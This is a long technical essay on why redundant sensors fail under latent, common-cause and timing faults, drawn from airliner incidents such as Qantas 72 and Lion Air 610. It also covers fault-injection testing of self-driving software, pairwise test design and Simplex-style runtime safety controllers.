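On 1 August 2005, Malaysia Airlines flight 124, a Boeing 777, was climbing out of Perth when its nose rose without any command from the pilots. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), the climb rate exceeded 10,000 feet per minute. The aircraft's speed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and the stall warning activated.

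The wrong data came from the air data inertial reference unit, a single box with six accelerometers, six gyroscopes and four processors. It could keep working with a failed part in any of these groups. A separate backup unit had four accelerometers.

The main unit's software was supposed to exclude failed sensors and calculate the aircraft's acceleration from the rest. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed. Most accelerometers fail to a reading of zero, but this one could still produce high values. The software excluded it and recorded the fault. But when the unit restarted, the software did not check the record, so it no longer treated accelerometer 5 as failed.

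This had no visible effect for four years, until accelerometer 6 failed. The software correctly excluded it but brought accelerometer 5 back into the calculation for the flight controls. Within a fraction of a second, the unit was reporting a downward acceleration of 2.3 g and marking the data as valid.

The unit's four working accelerometers were sufficient, since the groundspeed and position it also derives from acceleration remained correct. The flaw was in the software that chose sensors for the flight controls.

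A maintenance computer had recorded an internal fault from the first accelerometer failure, but Boeing did not require airlines to replace the unit until a second failure in the same group produced a status message for the crew. Boeing described earlier replacement as an economic decision, not a safety one. That would have been reasonable if the unit had successfully excluded the failed accelerometer. The latent fault was the software error, which predated the unit's certification. Other functions in one early version suppressed the error, and a revision in December 1998 exposed it again. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* uses the incident to examine the risks of masking.

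The certification tests never included the required sequence of a failure to a high value, a restart and a second failure. Six accelerometers give 30 ordered pairs, so covering such sequences would have taken only 240 tests if each accelerometer can fail to zero or to a high value and the unit either restarts between the failures or doesn't. But the testers would have had to realise that an ordinary restart mattered, which they could not have learned from a list of component failures.

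The upset was less severe because the flight computers compared some of the unit's accelerations with those from the backup unit and selected a middle value. Boeing had kept this feature even though analysis during development had indicated that the errors it guarded against could not occur.

Four weeks after the incident, the FAA ordered airlines to install the older software that suppressed the error. The unit's manufacturer then developed a corrected version and tested it by failing several parts and restarting the unit. Boeing also gave 777 crews a checklist for unreliable airspeed, which it had not provided before because the unit's redundancy was supposed to prevent the problem.

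### XL Airways 888T and Lufthansa 1829: two frozen vanes

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wings stall. Airliners measure it with small vanes on the fuselage that line up with the airflow. On Airbus aircraft with computerised flight controls, the computers normally lower the nose when the angle exceeds a limit.

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed off the French coast during a check flight at the end of its lease to XL Airways Germany, killing all seven people on board. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, reports in *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* that vanes 1 and 2 of the aircraft's three vanes stopped moving at about 32,000 feet and stayed still for the rest of the flight. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, workers had rinsed the aircraft without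 properly shielding the vanes. Water entered at least two of them and froze during the flight.

The French report, excerpted in Albright (2016), says that the two vanes stuck in almost identical positions. A comparison that keeps the two closest values would therefore reject the third. Later, at low altitude, the crew slowed the aircraft to check that the computers would prevent a stall. The actual angle of attack increased, but the frozen vanes still showed the angle from cruising flight, so they could not trigger the protection. The pilots did not know that the vanes had frozen, and they lost control.

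BEA addressed the circumstances of the check flight and the vanes with recommendations about flights without paying passengers and the qualification of equipment. The weakness in voting remained important because the same pattern of faults could have the opposite effect.

On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321, was climbing towards 31,000 feet when the co-pilot noticed an irregularity in the displayed speed limits and disconnected the autopilot. The *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, says that the aircraft began to descend and that the crew took about a minute to stop the descent, near 27,000 feet. Nobody was hurt.

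Two of the three vanes had again stuck at similar values. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* explains that the computer accepted the two similar values and rejected the third vane, which was working. The same source gives the false angle as 4.5°, while AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* (2015), which cites the investigators' data, gives a fixed value of 4.2° for the left vane.

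A reading frozen at 4.5° can be harmless early in a climb. The protection's limit falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and at 0.675 times that speed it had dropped to 4.2°. The false reading now exceeded the limit, so the computers lowered the nose although the real angle was safe. If the descent made the aircraft faster, the limit would fall further and the nose-down command would continue.

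According to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, normal sidestick inputs could not stop the protection, so the crew had to switch off two of the three air data units, which put the flight controls into a mode without that protection. European regulators then issued an emergency directive with a new procedure for crews. Switching off two units works even if the pilots don't know which vanes are wrong, because it leaves the computers without two matching values to act on.

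Three sensors were enough to detect these faults, but masking them would have required five. Disabling the protection whenever any vane disagreed would have prevented the Lufthansa descent, but it would also remove the protection every time a single vane failed, when a vote can normally preserve it. On the XL Airways flight, disabling the protection would have helped only if a warning had led the pilots to abandon the check.

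### Qantas 72: spikes 1.2 seconds apart

The Airbus A330 has one angle-of-attack vane on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand vanes can be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left. The flight computers therefore used the average of the left vane and one of the right-hand vanes, and kept the third for comparison.

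This problem occurred on a test flight of the related A340 in December 1991, when two vanes on one side were briefly wrong together and the computers rejected the correct one. Airbus changed the software in response. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes how the new version created a different weakness, which led to injuries to at least 119 people on Qantas flight 72 on 7 October 2008.

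The computers compared the vanes 25 times a second. If either main vane differed too much from the middle value of the three, the computers kept using the last good angle for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that vane's air data unit for the rest of the flight. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next average without comparing the vanes again or limiting how quickly the value could change. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could rely on an old angle while manoeuvring.

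The response depended on the timing of the error:

| Error | Response | Angle used |
|---|---|---|
| One main vane stays wrong for more than a second | Hold the last good angle, then exclude the vane | Correct |
| One brief spike | Hold the last good angle for 1.2 seconds | Correct |
| A second spike that ends before the hold does | Ignore it | Correct |
| A second spike present when the hold ends | Accept the reading | Wrong |
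| Two vanes wrong by similar amounts | Exclude the correct vane | Wrong |

On the Qantas flight, one of the three air data units began to send intermittent false values, probably because its processor was attaching the label for one quantity to the value of another. Two minutes later, a spike was present when a hold ended. The left vane's channel showed 50.6° and the right showed 2.3°, which averaged about 26°. The computers responded to the apparent stall by lowering the nose, and the pilots' sidestick inputs had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. Airbus reproduced the recorded movement in a simulation using these values.

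The same data also made healthy computers appear faulty. Each flight computer had two channels that performed the same calculation and compared their results. The channels sampled the vanes at slightly different times, which normally made the monitoring more robust but made their results disagree during the spikes. The first computer lost control of the elevators and the third shut down. After a second, milder pitch-down less than three minutes later, none of the three could trim the aircraft automatically.

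In its safety assessment, Airbus had considered a steadily drifting angle and isolated spikes, and concluded that the software could handle any failure of a single air data unit. The unit manufacturer's list of possible failures did not include repeated false spikes. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but had seen very few on any one flight.

That difference in frequency matters because each hold is another chance to end during a spike. Suppose spikes occur at random and take up 1% of the time. A single hold then has a 1% chance of ending during another spike. About 100 holds fit into two minutes, and the chance that at least one ends during a spike is about 63%. A test with one spike would probably miss the weakness, even though only one unit has to fail to expose it.

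The safety assessment did identify one way for false angles to cause such a pitch-down, with two units wrong at once. Airbus used the suppliers' failure analyses to calculate a probability of less than 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Its engineers had already identified the same scenario for the A320. The Lufthansa A321, a member of the A320 family, later pitched down this way when two vanes froze. The calculation concerned different aircraft, but the A321 event shows why failure rates for separate units are not enough to estimate the risk if one event can affect two vanes.

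Airbus redesigned the software, and the unit's manufacturer improved its built-in tests. Airbus also reviewed how the A330 and A340 processed other flight data and found some minor weaknesses, all of which mattered only when one of the three air data units was already unavailable.

### Lion Air 610: a second sensor that the function did not use

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack vanes, but MCAS, which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser to lower the nose, used only one of them on each flight and did not compare its readings with those of the other.

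Indonesian investigators found that the left vane's reading was about 21° too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor. MCAS did not use the reading from the other vane, which was correct, so one wrong sensor was enough to make it lower the nose repeatedly. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before they lost control.

Boeing changed the software to compare the two angle-of-attack vanes. If their readings differ by 5.5° or more with the flaps retracted, MCAS does not operate. MCAS also activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Comparing two vanes does not identify the faulty one, but detecting the disagreement is enough if the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS.

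Like the Airbus vote, the comparison can miss a fault when two vanes freeze at the same angle, because their readings agree. Boeing's later monitors address this by testing whether a vane behaves as expected for the phase of flight. A US law passed in December 2022 requires the 737 MAX family to have an enhanced angle-of-attack system that supplements the two vanes.

Such a test relies on the fact that, in still air with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly the nose's angle above the horizon minus the flight path's angle. If the nose is 6° above the horizon and the aircraft is climbing at 3°, the angle of attack should be about 3°. During the take-off run, the nose is nearly level, so the reading should be close to zero once the airflow is strong enough to align the vane, and should increase when the pilot raises the nose. A vane that reads 21° too high would fail this test before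 the aircraft left the ground.

This kind of test can also expose a frozen vane. On the XL Airways flight, two vanes stayed still while the aircraft descended from cruise and slowed, when their angles should have changed. But a healthy vane also moves very little in smooth, steady flight, so a monitor that flags any vane that stops moving would produce false alarms. The test also depends on other sensors. If it uses acceleration data to calculate the flight path, a fault like the one on Malaysia Airlines 124 could make it reject a healthy vane.

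### The 2024 rule on latent failures

In 2024 the FAA set specific limits on latent failures in new designs for large aircraft, closing a gap in its earlier rules. The agency wrote in the rule that it wanted to reduce the risk of accidents and incidents like those that had already occurred in service, and the risk from new flight-control technology. It also wanted to make safety assessments more consistent, because different rules had applied to different aircraft systems.

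The rule defines a significant latent failure as one that would produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition in combination with one or more other failures or events. Manufacturers must eliminate such failures where practical, and otherwise minimise how long they can remain hidden.

Stricter limits apply when two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could remain hidden, or latent, for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding more fault tolerance is impractical. Once a latent failure is present, the risk that another single failure will cause a catastrophe must be "remote", conventionally no more than 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. For each failure that would complete the combination, the probabilities of the latent failures that could precede it must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

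Suppose one aircraft in a million has a hidden failure, and the second failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour. The average risk is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the usual limit. But the affected aircraft has a risk of 10⁻³ per hour, 100 times the new limit, so the design would not comply. The earlier example, with one aircraft in a thousand and a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, has the same average risk but could meet both new limits. The usual limit on average risk still applies, and a design that used both new allowances in full would exceed it tenfold, at 10⁻⁸ per hour.

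The rule would probably not have prevented most of these incidents. On Malaysia Airlines 124, the maintenance computer had recorded the accelerometer failure, so it was not clearly latent. The software error was latent, but FAA guidance treats such errors as possible causes of failures rather than failures themselves. The Qantas upset required only one faulty unit, and water entered the A320's vanes during a single rinse.

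### Sorting the cases

The cases differ in how many inputs were wrong and in what made the protection fail:

| Case | Type of fault | Why redundancy failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle STS-124, 2008 | Single, Byzantine | Healthy computers received different data |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | Single | The function used only one vane |
| XL Airways 888T, 2008 | Common-cause | Two frozen vanes agreed |
| Lufthansa 1829, 2014 | Common-cause, probably | Two stuck vanes outvoted the correct one |
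| Malaysia Airlines 124, 2005 | Latent plus one | A second failure brought an excluded sensor back into use |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | Timing | The filter accepted a spike as a hold ended |

Some cases fit more than one description. Qantas 72 involved one faulty unit, but the accident also depended on a design error that had gone unnoticed since the early 1990s. Only XL Airways 888T, Lufthansa 1829 and Malaysia Airlines 124 involved two wrong or failed sensors.

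These cases show how redundancy can fail, but not how often, because investigators mostly study flights on which something went wrong. A collection of accident reports would omit six related events. The manufacturer of the 777's unit searched its records and found four other units in which two accelerometers had failed, none of which had reported wrong outputs. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the fault that produced false spikes on Qantas 72 occurred three times in more than 128 million hours of unit operation, and two of those occurrences caused no pitch-down.

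A single accident gives only a rough estimate of the accident rate, even when the number of flight hours is known. A330 and A340 aircraft had flown more than 28 million hours with one upset like the Qantas one, a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The bureau considered this acceptable for a "hazardous" event, for which the certification guidance allowed up to 10⁻⁷. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10⁻⁹, Airbus's stricter target, to 2 × 10⁻⁷, twice the permitted maximum.

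## 2019–2026: fault-injection tests of self-driving systems, and how few combine faults

Accident reports cover only the combinations of faults that have already happened in service. Engineers can look for others by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing a fault into a working system and observing the result. The TTP/C tests described earlier used heavy ions to do this. Researchers who study self-driving cars usually run the driving software in a simulator and alter the sensor data before it reaches the software, which is safer than testing on the road and cheaper than damaging real lidars.

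Most of these tests inject one fault per drive. Possenti and colleagues compared nine earlier surveys, benchmarks and testing tools, and found that three covered combined faults in part and none covered them fully.

### Why a camera, a lidar and a radar can't simply vote

Three angle-of-attack vanes measure the same angle, so a computer can compare their readings directly. A car's main sensors measure different things. A camera records colour and shape, but software has to infer distance from the picture. A lidar measures distance and shape accurately but can't detect the colour of a traffic light. A radar measures distance and closing speed but gives a much coarser outline of an object.

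The amount of redundancy therefore depends on the quantity being measured. A car may have three sources for the distance to a truck but only one for the colour of a traffic light. The earlier rule, n ≥ 2s + m + 1, allows no faults when a quantity has only one source, however many other sensors the car carries.

Using different types of sensors can prevent one cause from disabling them all. For example, a low sun might blind three identical cameras at once without affecting a radar. But this protection depends on the weather, since fog degrades both cameras and lidars.

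The software differs too. Marzullo's method has a proven guarantee for a given number of wrong sensors. Self-driving cars typically use neural networks, which learn from examples how to recognise objects and generally have no comparable proof. A network might cope well with a dead camera but badly with a lidar tilted by two degrees, and engineers have to test it to find out.

### FADE's search for faults that matter

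Random fault injection can miss most of the dangerous cases. DriveFI, a tool that NVIDIA researchers presented in 2019, used machine learning to choose which faults to inject. It found hundreds of safety-critical cases within hours, while weeks of random injection found few or none, according to *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (Matos, Durães and Cunha, 2025).

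In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach with FADE, which tests how a complete driving system responds to camera and lidar faults. They applied it to Baidu Apollo, driving software used in commercial self-driving services. Apollo processes camera and lidar data with separate deep-learning models, then merges the results.

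FADE has 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults. Some come from damage to the sensor, such as a cracked lens or worn-out laser beams, and others from the surroundings, such as snow on the lens or interference from another car's lidar. FADE models each fault mathematically, with adjustable parameters. The raindrop model adds semi-transparent streaks of varying length, angle and brightness to the picture. The tilted-lidar model rotates every measured point. At a distance of 40 metres, a two-degree tilt moves a point up or down by about 1.4 metres. The new position still looks valid, so this is a plausible-value fault.

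A car may crash in a difficult scenario even when its sensors work, so a crash during a test does not prove that the injected fault caused it. FADE first runs each scenario without a fault and repeats it with the fault only if the car drives safely. It then checks for four violations: colliding, obstructing another road user, breaking a speed limit or running a red light, and failing to reach the destination in time.

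FADE uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, to find the most harmful version of each fault. It starts with four random sets of parameters and runs the scenario with each. It scores each set by how much closer the car came to a collision than in the fault-free run and how far it strayed from its fault-free path. It then mixes the parameters of the best sets, changes some at random and tries again. The search ends when the best four sets stay the same for three generations.

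Tian and colleagues used 100 scenarios for each fault and repeated the whole experiment ten times. They considered a fault capable of causing violations in a scenario only if more than five of its versions did so. The average counts appear to be numbers of scenarios out of 100:

| Camera fault | Violations | Lidar fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Tilted lidar | 95.0 |
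| Colour noise from the image processor | 33.3 | Shifted lidar | 90.6 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 |
| Covered lens | 25.8 | Rain, snow or mud on the lidar | 85.8 |
| Blur | 25.0 | Signals from other lidars | 78.6 |
| Mud spots on the lens | 24.9 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Snow on the lens | 22.6 | Lost laser beams | 60.8 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | Circuit noise | 51.0 |
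| White balance shift | 9.4 | | |
| Ice on the lens | 2.7 | | |
| Six others, including a tilted or shifted camera | 0.2 to 1.8 | | |

The average is about 14 for a camera fault and 77 for a lidar fault. Tilting the camera almost never mattered, but tilting the lidar caused violations in nearly every scenario. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo uses the lidar's three-dimensional points directly to avoid obstacles, while the camera mainly helps to identify them. Unlike in a vote among three vanes, it therefore matters which sensor fails, because the lidar can make up for a poor picture but the camera can't make up for wrong distances.

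The white balance fault affected Apollo only at traffic lights. When the picture turned reddish, Apollo classified a green light as red and stopped. When it turned yellowish, Apollo classified a yellow light as green and drove through. The lidar was working but could not correct these errors because it does not detect colour.

Some of Tian and colleagues' explanations are less well supported than their violation counts. They say that snow and ice both block the lens heavily, which does not explain why ice caused only 2.7 violations. They also suggest that Apollo copes better with lost beams and circuit noise because it can adapt as a lidar slowly ages. But they injected these faults into individual test scenarios, so the experiment does not show adaptation over months or years.

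FADE searches for the worst version of each fault, so the counts also don't measure the probability of an accident. The 95 for tilted lidars means that FADE found harmful tilts in 95 scenarios, not that 95% of tilted lidars cause violations. The researchers left the severity of violations for later work. A car that stops in its lane and never reaches its destination counts as a violation, as does one that hits a pedestrian.

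Results also depend on how researchers model a fault. Tian and colleagues compared FADE with an existing benchmark that corrupts camera and lidar data in similar ways, using the same scenarios and search. The benchmark's version of misaligned sensors caused 52.5 violations, and FADE's caused 95.9. For lost lidar data, the counts were 50.6 and 60.8. FADE found fewer violations with randomly chosen parameters than with the genetic search.

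### Confetti, cardboard and a real car

Tian and colleagues then tried to reproduce some of the failures with a real vehicle running an educational version of Apollo. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it to imitate mud, and tilted or shifted the lidar by hand. They also shone a powerful torch at the sensors to imitate strong light, and used cardboard boxes in place of other road users.

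For each of these five faults, the researchers chose ten simulated failures at random and tried to reproduce them, then repeated this four more times with new selections. On average, the failures recurred in 60% of cases with the covered lens, 62% with confetti, 80% with the shifted lidar, 82% with the tilted lidar and 92% with strong light.

This is good evidence that the simulated faults resemble real ones. But the percentages don't measure how often a car with a tilted lidar would fail, because the researchers picked only cases that had already failed in simulation, from faults that had caused many violations. The researchers also don't describe matching drives without the fault, so some failures could have had another cause, such as Apollo reacting badly to a cardboard box.

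### When two faults do more harm than their sum

Two faults interact if their combined effect differs from what we would expect from their separate effects. A harmful interaction causes failures that neither fault would cause alone. The earlier example of a silent radar and a drifting lidar is an extreme case, because the car can mask either fault alone but not both together.

Totals from separate tests can hide an interaction. Suppose fault A causes violations in 30 of 100 scenarios and fault B in 40. If the faults don't interact, together they will cause violations in exactly the scenarios where at least one of them does alone. That total could range from 40, if B affects every scenario that A does, to 70, if they affect entirely different ones. If the two sets of scenarios are unrelated, the expected total is 58. Only a total above 70 would prove a harmful interaction. Researchers can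 detect smaller interactions by looking for scenarios that are safe with either fault alone but unsafe with both.

A second fault can also expose the first. Suppose a car raises an alarm when its lidar and radar readings differ by more than 2 metres. If the lidar overstates the distance to a truck by 1.5 metres, the alarm doesn't sound. If the radar then starts to understate the distance by 1.5 metres, the difference grows to 3 metres and triggers the alarm. But if the radar also overstates the distance by 1.5 metres, the two sensors agree and the alarm stays silent.

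FADE includes three combinations, each with a single cause. A bumpy road can tilt and shift the sensors, sleet can cover both the lens and the lidar, and strong light can dazzle both.

Tilting and shifting the sensors together caused 95.9 violations on average, barely more than the 95 for tilting the lidar alone. The combined count ranged from 93 to 99 over the ten runs, so the difference could be due to chance. The comparison is also a poor test of interaction, because one fault already causes 95 failures out of 100 and a second can add no more than five.

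Rain on both sensors caused 38.7 violations, compared with 10.2 for raindrops on the lens alone and 85.8 for contamination of the lidar alone. The lidar-only fault also includes snow, mist and mud, so the lower figure for rain on both sensors is not enough to conclude that a wet lens made the lidar's problem less harmful.

Strong light is the most interesting of the three because both sensors lose information about the same part of the scene. Tian and colleagues report that it significantly increases the frequency of violations, which they attribute to no sensor being able to supply the missing information. Separately, the two faults caused 28.1 and 65.7 violations, so together they could cause about 94 without interacting, if they affected different scenarios. Tian and colleagues do not report how many scenarios were safe with each fault alone but unsafe with both. Their explanation is plausible,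 but a scenario-by-scenario comparison would give it stronger support.

FADE concentrates on single faults because, according to Tian and colleagues, simultaneous faults in several sensors are rare in real traffic. This is reasonable for two independent faults that begin at the same moment, but a lasting fault can overlap with later ones. If a pothole tilts a lidar and nobody notices for a month, every period of low sun or rain that month adds a second fault. FADE does not cover such sequences because it does not combine faults with different causes.

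### Silent and noisy sensors in Autoware

Matos and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. They injected faults into the lidar, the satellite navigation receiver and the inertial measurement unit, which contains a gyroscope and an accelerometer. In each run, one sensor either stopped sending data or sent very noisy data from a chosen point until the end of the drive.

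The route had five such points: a straight road, a stop sign, a right turn, a pedestrian crossing and an intersection without signals. If the car completed the route without an incident, the researchers considered the fault tolerated. If it failed to arrive within three minutes but did not hit anything or leave its route, they counted this as a safe failure. FADE would count the same outcome as a violation, so the results of the two studies are hard to compare.

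Faults in the lidar and gyroscope were the most serious and often led to erratic driving and collisions. Autoware tolerated faults in satellite navigation and the accelerometer well.

The choice of sensors is part of the explanation. The researchers left out the camera because it did not work in their version of Autoware, and the vehicle had no radar, so only the lidar could detect pedestrians. The test therefore shows what happens when a car without redundant sensors loses its lidar, and does not measure how well Autoware combines redundant sensors.

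The car did have some redundancy for finding its own position. Autoware can match lidar scans to a detailed map, so it might drive well with poor satellite data. But Matos and colleagues note that scan matching performs poorly in tunnels, on open highways and after snowfall has changed the surroundings. The finding that Autoware tolerates satellite faults applies to a city route with a working lidar. Testing satellite faults where scan matching performs poorly could give a different result.

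The study injects both silence and noise, the two kinds of fault that redundancy handles differently. However, random noise is an easier problem than many plausible-value faults. Severe lidar noise moved each point in a random direction by between 2% and 10% of its distance from the sensor. A 10% error at 40 metres is 4 metres. If 100 points on the back of a truck have independent errors of that typical size, their average is off by only about 0.4 metres, because most of the errors cancel. A 4-metre calibration error would move all the points together, so averaging would not help.

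Matos and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are often neither random nor independent from one moment to the next. They list constant offsets, drift, frozen outputs, delays and intermittent dropouts as faults that their tool could include later. The satellite receiver noise may have been larger than they intended, because they equate 0.0002 degrees with about 10 metres, but 0.0002 degrees of latitude is about 22 metres.

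### A cracked lens fills with moisture

The toolkit by Possenti and colleagues has 94 fault-injection routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidars and 26 for radars. It alters recordings from Boreas, a public set of sensor data from a car. Many routines have four severity levels, and users can choose when a fault starts and how long it lasts. The toolkit records which fault it added to each frame, so developers can check whether their detection software finds it.

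Nine of the routines are "synergistic", three for each type of sensor. In one of them, moisture enters a camera through a crack in the lens. The crack makes moisture more likely, and together they scatter light in a way that neither would alone. A risk calculation therefore has to include both the higher chance of a double fault and the greater harm it causes.

FADE models a broken lens and mist on the lens separately, and they caused 34.2 and 0.2 violations respectively. It never combines the two, because it pairs only faults with the same environmental cause. Its results therefore don't show whether mist, which caused few violations alone, would cause more if the lens were also broken.

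Other entries pair a lidar's unsteady scanning mechanism with fog, and a heat-deformed radar housing with reflections from nearby structures. Possenti and colleagues expect such combinations to resemble ordinary clutter or changes in the scene, so a detector designed for single faults might miss them.

They derived these combinations by reasoning from the single faults, not by collecting cases from real cars. To their knowledge, nobody had systematically catalogued how different simultaneous faults interact before. Their six types of combination are a starting point for such a catalogue, but do not show which are most common or most harmful.

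The toolkit also does not measure how faults affect driving. The researchers applied five faults to a single frame from each sensor and displayed the altered images. For some of the lidar and radar examples, they tried 100 random patterns and chose the one with the most visible effect. They did not calibrate the severity levels against damaged sensors, and they advise users to treat results as evidence of sensitivity, not as safety figures. To measure the effect on driving, researchers would have to feed the altered data to driving software. Even then, recorded data does not change when the software brakes, so they would need a simulator to test whether the car avoids a collision.

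The two studies also define "silent failure" differently. Matos and colleagues stop the sensor's messages, which a timer can detect. In the toolkit, a camera with a silent failure repeats its last good picture, like the frozen camera described earlier, and a lidar delivers a scan with no points. A timer would detect neither fault, and the software could mistake the empty scan for an empty road unless it checks for points from the ground, which a working lidar should detect.

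### From 376 tests to 46,000

The toolkit's 94 routines make it possible to estimate how much work it would take to test pairs. At four levels of severity, there are 94 × 4 = 376 single-fault tests. The number of ways to choose two faults on different types of sensor is

41 × 27 + 41 × 26 + 27 × 26 = 2,875.

Each fault in a pair can have any of four severities, so there are 2,875 × 16 = 46,000 tests. Both totals are upper limits, because some faults, such as a complete loss of data, have only one severity. Combining faults on all three types of sensor would add as many as 1.8 million tests.

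The pairs must also be tested in driving scenarios. With 100 scenarios for each and one minute per run, the single faults would take 26 days on one computer and the pairs almost nine years. Testing each pair with the faults starting together and with either one starting first would triple the time for the pairs. Researchers could divide the work among many computers, but a search like FADE's needs several runs for each scenario.

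The toolkit can already produce many of these pairs. It puts at most one fault in a frame, but it handles the camera, lidar and radar data separately, so a user could schedule a camera fault and a lidar fault for the same few seconds. To combine two faults in the same sensor, the user would have to use the nine built-in combinations or write new ones.

### Covering every pair with fewer tests

Software testers face a similar problem when a program has many settings. They often use a pairwise covering array, a list of tests in which every pair of values for any two settings occurs at least once. For example, suppose a lens can be clean or dirty, a road dry or wet, and the time day or night. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

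| Lens | Road | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Dry | Day |
| Clean | Wet | Night |
| Dirty | Dry | Night |
| Dirty | Wet | Day |

The last of the four tests will catch a program that fails whenever the lens is dirty and the road is wet, but all four will miss one that fails only when it is also night, because none combines all three conditions. Testing pairs instead of every combination eliminates more tests as the number of settings grows. Ten settings with two values each have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair of values.

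Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found evidence that this approach works for ordinary software. They examined failure reports from several kinds of program, including medical device software and a web browser. One or two conditions were enough to trigger most of the failures, and none required more than six. If that is also true of another program, testing all pairs will find most of its faults, and testing all combinations of six will find nearly all of them.

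Covering arrays reduce the number of tests less when the settings are sensor faults. With four severities per fault and one healthy state, the toolkit gives the camera up to 165 states, the lidar 109 and the radar 105. Every camera state must be tested with every lidar state, so the array needs at least 165 × 109 = 17,985 tests. That number is also enough, because the tester can vary the radar state across those tests to cover every pair that involves the radar.

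This is less than half of 46,000, but nearly all the tests would have faults in all three sensors. If the car stops because it has no usable data, the tester learns little about how it handles the camera and lidar faults alone. A third fault can also hide the effect of the other two, as in the example of two distance errors that agree.

A better use of covering arrays is to vary the driving conditions while injecting only two faults at a time. With ten two-valued conditions, such as day or night and wet or dry, testing each of the 2,875 fault pairs under every combination of conditions would take 2.9 million runs at one severity. A covering array reduces this to 17,250 runs.

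### Order and timing

The NIST evidence is about how many conditions a failure requires, so it is less reassuring when the failure also depends on their timing. The upset on Malaysia Airlines 124 required only three events, but the restart had to come between the two accelerometer failures.

A test plan can cover every pairwise order of events and still miss the case where the unit restarts between two accelerometer failures. For example, one test might restart the unit, then fail accelerometer 5, then accelerometer 6, and a second test might run the same events in reverse. Together, the tests cover both orders of every pair, but neither restarts the unit between the two failures.

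Exact timing is harder still, because there are infinitely many possible delays. On Qantas 72, a second false spike mattered only if it was present when the 1.2-second hold ended. A tester who tried very short spikes at delays of half a second, five seconds and a minute would have missed the failure. Someone who knew about the hold could have chosen 1.2 seconds, so the software's own time limits are a good place to start. A search like FADE's could also treat the delay between faults as a parameter.

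The toolkit can delay sensor data in fixed steps, up to 0.8 seconds for camera and lidar frames and 2 seconds for radar frames. At 25 metres per second, a car travels 20 metres in 0.8 seconds. If two sensors are late by the same amount, both may show another vehicle in the same outdated position.

Testers can also generate fault sequences at random with a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next event depends only on the current state. In 2023, researchers used this approach for compound failures of aircraft actuators, the devices that move the control surfaces. For a car, the states might be "all sensors healthy", "lidar drifting", "radar silent" and "lidar drifting and radar silent". A program generates each test sequence by repeatedly picking the next state according to the assigned probabilities. Some sequences reach the double fault with the lidar failing first, and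 others with the radar failing first.

The chain can also represent shared causes. For example, the tester can add a fog state in which camera and lidar faults are both more likely. Repairs are transitions back towards health, and a fault that nobody notices has a low probability of repair.

With realistic probabilities, nearly all the sequences would be uneventful. If two sensors each fail independently at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, both will fail during a ten-hour drive about once in a million drives. The tester can raise both rates a hundredfold, so that about one drive in 110 includes both failures. To estimate the real risk, the tester then counts each of those drives as about one ten-thousandth of a drive. The accuracy of the estimate still depends on the original failure rates and the assumption that the sensors fail independently.

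The next state of a Markov chain also depends only on the current state. To generate the sequence on Malaysia Airlines 124, the chain would need separate states for an accelerometer that failed before the last restart and one that failed after it.

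## 2001–2026: runtime governance under single and compound faults

Engineers use fault injection to learn how a machine reacts to bad data, and runtime governance to limit what it may do when its data are bad. An early method, Simplex, switches from a complex controller to a simple one. Newer methods score how trustworthy the sensors are and restrict the machine in steps as the scores fall. All of these methods can handle many single faults, but two faults together may cause a needless stop, or may even let the machine go faster when it has less information.

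### A complex controller with a simple backup

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the Simplex design in 2001 as a way to use software that is too complex to verify. A sophisticated controller normally runs the machine, with a much simpler, verified one as backup. A decision module checks the machine's state many times a second and switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state in which the backup could no longer keep it safe.

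If a warehouse robot's backup only brakes, the module has to switch before the stopping distance exceeds the clear space ahead. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a literature review, calculates the stopping distance as

vt + v² / 2a + margin,

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs 0.95 metres. If it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear space, it has to brake.

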